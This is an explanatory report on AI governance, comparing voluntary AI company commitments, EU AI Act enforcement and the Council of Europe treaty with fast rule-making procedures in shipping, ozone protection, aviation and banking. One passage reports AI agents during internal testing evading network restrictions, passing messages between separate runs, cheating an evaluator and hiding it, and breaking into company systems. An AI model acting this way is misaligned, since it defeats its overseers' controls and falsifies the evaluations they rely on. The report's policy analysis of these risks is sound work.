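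Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise. Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is somewhat persuasive, since a pause by one company might achieve little if less careful rivals continued and overtook it. But the same argument applied in 2023, and a pledge that depends on having a lead will tend to lapse when competition is strongest.

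The change was easy to make because Anthropic wrote the pledge, decided what counted as adequate and could rewrite both. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) identifies this as the general weakness of voluntary commitments. Companies don't have to justify safety decisions to any outside forum, and when one lowers its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow. The study rates such commitments as failing on four of its six criteria and strained on the other two. Stelling and colleagues had already noticed in 2025 that commitments were becoming weaker between versions, usually without a published explanation. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the change reflects new knowledge or a concession on safety.

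Companies can also strengthen their promises. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Microsoft AI opened a draft code of conduct for its own models to six weeks of public comment, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes a general move from principles towards specific requirements in how companies develop, test and release their models. The September 2026 White House Accord adds outside auditors, but it also has no legal means of enforcement. All these promises are as easy to withdraw as the pause pledge was.

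### Do the old texts fit the new models?

Companies made the first of these promises in July 2023, when GPT-4 was the best-known model. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a time horizon roughly 200 times as long as GPT-4's.

The texts have lasted better than this suggests, mainly because they contain few numbers. The Bletchley signatories named cybersecurity, biotechnology and loss of control as their main worries, and all three are still on the Commission's list of large-scale risks in 2026. The promise made in Seoul to set thresholds and act on them does not depend on any particular model or test.

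The White House commitments' description of the models they cover has aged worst. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, that now covers nearly every new model of any size. The September version applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model. If that means the most advanced at the time of each release, a company whose best model has a 12-hour time horizon could release another with a six-hour horizon without the commitments applying, although the new model would be far more capable than anything available in 2023.

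A larger gap is timing, because several of the White House promises were about making products safe before public release. *Who Can Say No?* recounts that between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions, passed messages between runs that were meant to be separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. All of this happened during internal training and testing, so a check before release would have come too late.

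The Seoul commitments deal with this better because they cover risks across a model's whole life, including "as appropriate, before and during training". But Stelling and colleagues found that most of the companies' own frameworks scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. On loss of control, the frameworks mostly described research still to be done instead of existing safeguards.

### Why the EU code may last longer

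Signing the EU code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are law. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The code describes one way to meet these duties. Meta gained little freedom by refusing to sign, because it must still meet them and show the Commission how it does so.

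Anthropic could remove its pause pledge without consequence, but if it left the EU code, it would keep the same legal duties and lose an accepted way of showing that it complies with them. The code is also harder to cancel than an American executive order, because Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to remove the duties behind it.

California has used a similar method. Its 2025 law requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues report that a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law gives some legal weight to a promise that eight companies ignored after Seoul. But it may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because they can be fined for breaking specific commitments. The EU code reduces this problem by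 specifying what a framework must contain.

Rules backed by a statute may still not last. The EU has already postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems because the harmonised standards were late, and lawmakers could weaken the rules for general-purpose models in the same way. The code was also only 17 months old in December 2026, which is too young to judge whether it will last. Biden's order seemed secure at ten months but was later revoked.

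### What the Commission has enforced so far

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to correct a fault, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion.

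The AI Office, the responsible part of the Commission, used the first of these powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the Office's first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets. In one, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, independent testing and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office.

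The summer's incidents gave the safety questions some urgency. A Commission spokesman said it was high time that developers got their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

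By early December the Commission had not publicly announced a fine or a recall under these rules. Its procedure for fines was still in draft in October. The draft would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Rijo (2026) explains in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that each of six investigative steps would restart this period, but the total could not exceed ten years. If the period for a violation began in December 2026, it would normally end in December 2031 and could not extend beyond December 2036.

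Long limitation periods help an authority that needs time to build a case, but they do less against a fast-moving risk, since a fine in 2035 would concern a model nobody had used for years. Orders to correct or withdraw a model matter more against such a risk, but the Commission needs evidence before it can issue one. It is building its own secure facilities for testing models, and 60 independent experts advise it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

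For now, the Commission relies heavily on what companies tell it. Several civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, raised this in an open letter to EU leaders in November. They wanted the Commission to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results, and to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and market withdrawals where necessary.

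A written question is a modest form of enforcement, but it is stronger than anything in the other five agreements. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer and can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient. Nobody has comparable powers under the Seoul commitments or the Hiroshima code.

### The slower, binding convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, chose a traditional treaty. In 2019 a committee began studying whether one was feasible, and a second committee negotiated the text from 2022. Foreign ministers adopted it in May 2024, and it opened for signature that September. The Council's 46 member states negotiated alongside the EU and 11 other countries, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*.

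Parties to the convention must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. People affected by an important decision must be able to find out about the system involved and challenge it. Governments must also assess risks and be able to ban some uses, according to the Council of Europe's summary. A Conference of the Parties would monitor compliance but can't start until the convention is in force.

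That requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. By 23 October 2026, 20 countries and the EU had signed, but only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them by member states. It takes effect three months after the last required ratification, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*. Even if four countries had ratified in December 2026, it could not have entered into force before the spring of 2027, about eight years after the work began.

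Ratification is slow partly because parliaments have to approve it and ministries have to check national law, and partly because signing already gives a government some of the credit. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) cites the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's term for this, "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty that is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal of support. Even before they ratify the convention, signatories have a duty under the general law of treaties not to defeat its purpose.

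The convention's text should age well, because its drafters avoided regulating any particular technology. Its coverage is the larger problem, because each country may choose how to deal with private companies, and national defence and most research and development are exempt. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect. The OpenAI incidents of 2026 happened during a private company's internal training and testing, so the convention probably wouldn't have covered them unless the tests were likely to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

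The convention's entry into force would change little for AI companies in Europe. When the EU ratified, it declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, which they already have to follow.

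## Which faster procedures exist, and could AI bodies use them?

Shipping, ozone protection and aviation have procedures that can change a binding rule in a few hours to about two years. Bodies that deal with AI could copy them, but each procedure depends on something that AI mostly lacks: a treaty already in force, an agreed quantity to adjust, or a national authority that can act at once. The European Union comes closest, because the Commission can order a company to restrict or recall a model. Basel III also includes a capital buffer that national authorities can raise and lower without negotiating a new agreement.

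| Procedure | Case | Time from decision to binding effect | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit acceptance | Ship and port security rules, December 2002 | Almost 19 months | A treaty already in force |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Limits on ozone-damaging chemicals, November 2018 | About 7 months | An agreed quantity to adjust |
| Emergency airworthiness directive | European grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, March 2019 | Same day | A national or regional authority with power to act |

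### Tacit acceptance in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the United Nations agency for shipping. Its best-known treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), covers matters such as lifeboats and fire protection. Members adopted amendments to the 1960 version six times between 1966 and 1973, but IMO's *Conventions* recounts that none came into force. Each amendment needed formal acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and too few governments accepted.

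In 1974 members adopted a new convention that included the failed amendments and changed what silence meant. The procedure, called tacit acceptance, now works like this:

1. A committee of member states adopts an amendment, by a two-thirds vote if necessary.
2. IMO sends the text to all parties, which normally have two years to object. The committee can shorten this to one year.
3. The amendment fails only if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors hold at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.
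4. Otherwise it comes into force six months later for every party that did not object.

With 150 parties, an amendment needed 100 acceptances under the old rule, whereas under the new rule it takes effect unless 51 parties object, or fewer if the objectors have very large fleets. Amendments now generally come into force within 18 to 24 months. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, IMO members adopted new security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, and the rules were binding by July 2004.

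IMO members also chose to limit how often their new rules take effect. Frequent changes are expensive for shipowners, so amendments to SOLAS normally take effect only once every four years, with shorter intervals in exceptional circumstances (IMO's *Guidance on Entry into Force of Amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention*). The next date is 1 January 2028, according to *Future IMO and ILO Legislation* (2025). In June 2025 members adopted new rules on the ladders and other equipment that harbour pilots use to board ships. These rules become binding 30 months after adoption, although IMO's *Voluntary Early Implementation of the Amendments to SOLAS Regulation V/23* (2025) allows governments to apply them earlier. An amendment adopted in late 2026 would miss the 2028 date and normally have to wait until 2032.

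### The shipping climate talks

Tacit acceptance shortens only the wait after adoption. In April 2025 IMO members approved the draft Net-Zero Framework, which would set a standard for ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed it. They planned to adopt it that October and bring it into force in late 2027. By October the United States and Saudi Arabia were leading a campaign against it, and some delegations proposed replacing tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance, which would have required formal approval from two-thirds of the parties, representing at least half of world tonnage (CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework*).

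The shipowners' association BIMCO thought this would probably have delayed the framework well beyond 2027, if it came into force at all. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) says that Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn just before a vote on the acceptance procedure, and members agreed to adjourn for a year.

IMO member states did not vote on the framework in 2026 either. At a meeting that ended on 4 December, they agreed on the outline of a new text, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes as weaker in several ways. The new rules would come into force in 2029 at the earliest. IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a vote at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and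 certification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

Tacit acceptance may even have made these talks harder. Under the old procedure, a government that disliked an amendment could let it be adopted and then never accept it. Under tacit acceptance, opponents have a stronger reason to block adoption, especially if their ships would have to comply in foreign ports anyway. The subject of the treaty also limits what the procedure can do. By November 2026 several delegations were arguing that compulsory payments did not belong in the pollution treaty that members were trying to amend, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026).

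Governments cannot yet use tacit acceptance for AI because no AI treaty is in force. The Council of Europe's convention still lacks the ratifications it needs, and its amendment clause requires every party to accept a change. Governments could write tacit acceptance into a new AI treaty, with general duties in the main text and technical requirements in an annex that is easier to amend. The treaty would first have to enter into force, which took more than five years for the 1974 shipping convention.

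Even then, 18 to 24 months is long for frontier AI. Time horizons would grow 23- to 64-fold in that period if they doubled every four months, and 6- to 11-fold if they doubled every seven. An annex would therefore suit reporting duties better than lists of tests.

### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The parties can change the limits for any chemical already listed through an "adjustment", which needs no ratification. They base these decisions on regular scientific and technical assessments, according to the treaty text reproduced in the Attorney General's Chambers' *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia* (2023). They try to reach consensus at their annual meeting. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided that it includes most of the developing countries voting and most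 of the other countries voting.

The decision then binds every party, including any that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the United Nations circulates it, under the clause quoted in University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. At a meeting in Quito that ended on 9 November 2018, the parties changed the limits for a group of refrigerant chemicals so that a few special uses, such as existing fire-protection equipment, could continue. The UN sent its notice on 21 December, and the change became binding on 21 June 2019 (United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018)). An earlier set of changes took eight months, from December 1995 to August 1996.

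The parties have used adjustments to tighten limits far more than to loosen them. The original text required developed countries to halve their use of the main ozone-damaging chemicals by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Adjustments let them do this without renegotiating the treaty each time the science became more worrying.

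Adding a new family of chemicals is much slower because it requires an amendment that each country must ratify. The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons, climate-warming chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners. ECOLEX's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* records that the amendment was adopted after seven years of negotiations and entered into force in January 2019. According to the Dutch government's Treaty Database, Pakistan, Mauritania, Azerbaijan and Malta ratified what is almost certainly the same amendment only in the last months of 2025.

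Adjustments are quick because the parties agreed in advance on what to measure. They count each chemical in tonnes and multiply by a factor for the damage it does to ozone:

Controlled amount = tonnes × ozone-depleting potential

The refrigerant HCFC-22 has a factor of 0.055, so 1,000 tonnes of it count as 55 tonnes. Delegates at a later meeting can argue about the permitted total without renegotiating how to calculate it.

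Governments have no comparable quantity for AI. Training compute is the nearest, and the EU can already change its compute threshold without passing a new law. But a tonne of a given chemical does the same damage whoever releases it, whereas two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in what they can do and how well their developers control them. Even if governments agreed to count compute, they would still have to agree on a first international limit before they could adjust it. The ozone negotiators also had an advantage because chemical companies were developing substitutes and could profit from selling them.

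### Emergency directives and the 737 MAX

An airworthiness directive is a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, engine or part. Operators may not fly an affected aircraft unless they comply. When the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), learns of a fault from a crash, an incident report or the manufacturer, it decides whether other aircraft of the same design are likely to have it. Normally the FAA then publishes a proposed directive and takes comments for about 45 days. In an emergency it can skip this step and send the directive straight to owners and operators, who must follow it as soon as they receive it. Under international civil aviation rules, regulators also share such information with other countries, which can then act on their own aircraft.

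On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that required airlines to add instructions for this situation to the flight manual. The directive did not name the software, and it let the aircraft keep flying. That December an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software.

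A second 737 MAX, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019 and killed 157 people. China grounded the model the next day. The European Union's regulator followed on 12 March with an emergency directive that took effect that evening, and the FAA prohibited flights on 13 March under a separate power. They didn't need an international meeting because each authority could act on its own territory and on its own airlines.

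Letting the aircraft fly again took far longer. In August 2020 the FAA proposed changes to the software and other parts, with the usual 45 days for comment. It lifted the ban that November, 20 months after imposing it. Regulators could impose the ban quickly because they did not have to agree on the right repair.

An AI regulator would have some technical advantages over the FAA. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a fault in one copy is probably in all of them. If customers reach the model only through its developer's computers, the developer can switch it off everywhere within minutes. But nobody can reliably recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

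Legal authority is a bigger difficulty. The Commission can recall models in the EU, but no American agency has a general power to do so, and most leading developers are American. Aviation regulators also had a century of accident investigations to help them decide when to ground an aircraft. An AI regulator would need access to incident records and would need to decide beforehand what evidence is enough to stop a model.

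### A buffer that changes without a new agreement

The countercyclical capital buffer, part of Basel III, makes banks hold extra capital during credit booms so that they can absorb losses afterwards without cutting lending. Members of the Basel Committee agreed on the method in 2010. Each national authority sets the buffer for lending in its own country, usually between zero and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets.

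The authority starts from the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between a country's ratio of private debt to national income and the long-term trend of that ratio. The Basel guide sets no buffer for gaps below 2 percentage points and the full 2.5% for gaps above 10. In between, it rises in a straight line:

Buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

If private debt is 166% of GDP and the trend is 160%, the gap is 6 points and the guide gives a buffer of 1.25%. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets in that country would need $1.25 billion of extra capital.

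Under what the Basel Committee calls "guided discretion", the authority must take the formula's result into account and explain its decision publicly, but it may choose a different figure. It needs this freedom because the formula can produce the wrong result. In a recession, the ratio of debt to GDP can rise simply because GDP falls, so the formula may produce a higher buffer exactly when banks need relief.

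Banks normally get up to 12 months' notice of an increase in the buffer, while a cut can take effect at once. On 11 March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the Bank of England cut the British buffer from 1% to zero. A bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets in Britain could immediately use £1 billion of capital it had been holding for the buffer. Other members' authorities must apply a country's buffer, up to 2.5%, to their own banks' lending there. One regulator can therefore change the requirements for foreign banks without negotiating with their governments.

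Discretion also allows an authority to do nothing. The United States had never raised its buffer above zero by 2025.

### A similar buffer for AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes applying this idea to the models that AI companies run internally for research, testing and production. In banking, "macro-prudential" rules address risks that build up across the whole system, not only those at a single bank. Mehta argues that AI companies' own safety policies resemble rules for individual banks, and that nobody watches for dangers building up across several companies.

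His design has two parts. A government office would collect reports of dangerous abilities and security failures and pass them to expert groups with plans prepared in advance. Companies would also calculate three figures for each model, and poor results would trigger stricter controls. The first figure estimates how much damage a model could do:

Compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

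Autonomy and reach are scores between 0 and 1, measured against the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. The second figure is the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with less weight given to hours from testers who depend on the company or have limited access. The third is a score for how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

Mehta gives the example of an invented model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. He multiplies this figure by his best estimates for autonomy (0.70) and reach (0.15) to get 3.15 × 10^25, which is below his example threshold of 5 × 10^25 for the strictest tier. But because the company has disclosed only part of what the model can access, he uses the upper ends of his ranges, 0.85 and 0.25. The result rises to about 6.4 × 10^25, so the company faces tighter controls because it withheld information.

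The model's 1,680 hours of testing count as only 588, short of the 1,000 that the strictest tier requires, and its safety score is also too low. The company would have to restrict the model's network access, stop it from writing to a system that feeds into products, and pay for an independent evaluation before giving the model more users or tools.

The countercyclical part uses a "Capability Surge Index", based mainly on how quickly the leading companies' combined compute at risk is growing. Requirements would tighten when the index rose and relax when progress slowed. As with the bank buffer, officials would have to respond publicly to the index but could depart from it. Mehta wants the index to be calculated over weeks or a few quarters, not years. If a model crossed a preset danger threshold, officials could tighten controls without waiting for the index.

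The paper offers a detailed design but no experiments. Its thresholds are illustrative, and Mehta proposes testing the system first in exercises, for example by simulating the theft of a model and measuring how quickly people respond. He acknowledges that neither of the American agencies he suggests for the job can currently require companies to report incidents. He also lists substantial differences from banking, including that companies have no balance sheet of abilities for an auditor to check and that no central bank could rescue the system after a model escaped control. He admits that precise-looking figures could give false assurance.

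Another weakness of the formula is that it measures autonomy relative to the most advanced system, so an older model's score falls whenever a rival releases a more autonomous one. If the industry's leading system became twice as autonomous, the invented model's cautious score would fall from 6.4 × 10^25 to 3.2 × 10^25, and the model would leave the strictest tier without becoming any safer. A fixed scale, or a rule that scores cannot fall for this reason alone, would avoid the problem.

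AI also probably has no equivalent of the credit cycle. Extra capital is useful because credit booms end and banks can then draw on it. AI abilities usually persist even if their growth slows for a while, so relaxing the controls during a slowdown could leave a dangerous model less closely watched. Mehta replies that rules are more likely to survive a change of government if officials visibly relax them. To meet that need, officials could relax paperwork but keep the controls on any model that still has the dangerous ability.

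Guided discretion is the easiest part of the design to copy. Governments could agree on a common indicator and require each regulator to respond publicly to it within a month, leaving the response to national law. They would not have to negotiate again each time the indicator moved.

### Faster findings from the International AI Safety Report

Scientific advice can be issued faster than rules because nobody has to follow it. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit, came out in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and his colleagues decided that one report a year was too slow, so they published two short "Key Updates" in between, on 15 October and 25 November 2025.

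The October update covered new abilities and their risks. It reported that developers had added safeguards to recent models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The November update covered technical safeguards and risk management. The October update came almost nine months after the full edition, so governments that relied on the full edition alone would have had an outdated picture for much of the year.

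The updates were quick partly because independent experts control the text. Governments nominate advisers who comment on it, but governments do not have to approve every line. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, requires line-by-line government approval of key documents, which gives governments a stake in the findings but takes much longer. One IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, according to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023).

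The Safety Report could tell governments when a limit on AI needs to change, as the expert assessments do for the ozone treaty. Governments currently have no common limit on AI, so each decides for itself whether to act on an update.

### Proposals for new AI bodies

Ho and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, describe four bodies that governments could create. A commission would assess the science, as the IPCC does for climate change. A governance organisation would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A third body would give more countries access to advanced AI, and a fourth would carry out joint safety research.

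The governance organisation that Ho and colleagues describe is the closest to a Basel Committee for AI, though they compare it mainly with the Financial Action Task Force and the aviation and nuclear agencies. They expect speed to be a serious problem, and suggest working with quicker expert bodies and letting a small group of leading AI countries deal first with urgent risks. But they warn that such a group may find it harder to recruit other countries later.

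They propose to address that difficulty by making membership valuable. Countries could offer members access to advanced models or computing power, or refuse imports of AI from places that do not meet the standard. Aviation already works somewhat like this, because countries can refuse flights from places with inadequate safety oversight. But an import ban would be a weak threat against the United States or China, since most other countries depend on models from one or both.

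Other proposals are modeled on the FSB. In 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested a "Geotechnology Stability Board" that would watch for dangers from AI and coordinate national regulators when one appeared. Such a board would need no treaty and could start quickly, as the FSB did in 2009. But like the FSB, it would depend on national regulators, and few countries have one for frontier AI. The existing financial bodies are no substitute. When the Basel Committee discussed AI in September 2026, it agreed to review whether its categories of operational loss still suit banks, with a focus on cyber risk and AI (Mondaq).

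Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair, told the G20 in August that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald (2026), in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). In an article on 30 September, he argued that the most advanced models increasingly learn from their own output, so people could lose the ability to intervene. He called "rigorous model testing" before and after release "a sensible starting point". According to Ingham (2026), in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*, he thought a formal framework might emerge over time but did not think governments should start with one. He also wanted Britain's AI Security Institute to work faster.

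Bailey's order has practical advantages. Testing institutes already exist and can share methods without a treaty. Their results would also give later negotiators firmer evidence than predictions. The Bank of England had already called in July for more international coordination of tests before wider release, according to Investment International's *Bank of England governor rebuffs cybersecurity aspersions but calls for international alignment*.

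But a test protects people only if somebody acts on the result. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying despite an estimate of 15 more crashes. If testers found a dangerous ability in an American model tomorrow, the developer would largely decide what to do about it. Governments could follow Bailey's advice and still pass one short law now, giving an authority the power to delay or suspend a model that fails, without first settling the rest of the framework.

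### What speed costs

Fast procedures save time mainly by giving people fewer chances to object. An emergency directive skips public comment. Tacit acceptance can bind a small country to an amendment its officials never had time to study. When Europe's standards bodies shortened their procedure for the AI Act, experts who had worked on the drafts objected. Critics fear that rules made this way will contain more mistakes and that people will be less willing to follow them. The first 737 MAX directive illustrates the risk of mistakes, since the FAA acted within nine days but chose too weak a measure.

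Slow procedures can also lose people's trust. A requirement for wide agreement favours governments that are content with the existing rules. Pacific island states had already accepted the shipping framework as a compromise, and each postponement leaves them with more climate damage. During the December 2026 talks, Tonga said it feared that the remaining differences would be impossible to resolve at the next meeting. Carbon Brief reports that Tuvalu's foreign minister suggested pursuing the issue elsewhere, for example at the International Court of Justice.

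Regulators can also act first and consult afterward. The FAA banned flights without asking for comments, then took them on the repairs. An AI authority could similarly suspend a model for a few weeks on limited evidence, then hear from the developer and outside experts before deciding on lasting conditions.

Expiry dates are a common safeguard for rules made in a hurry. Mehta would make legislators renew his reporting system periodically so that a future government could not simply inherit and misuse it. But expiry dates do not guarantee careful review. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. It extended the deadline briefly, then made 14 of the powers permanent in 2006.

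In a body that decides by consensus, an expiry date lets any member end a rule by refusing to renew it. Without one, any member can keep a rule in force by refusing to change it, even after it has become outdated. An expiry date therefore suits a temporary suspension, which should end unless there is still good evidence for it. For a lasting duty, such as reporting incidents, a compulsory review on a fixed date is safer, because the duty continues while members argue about how to improve it.
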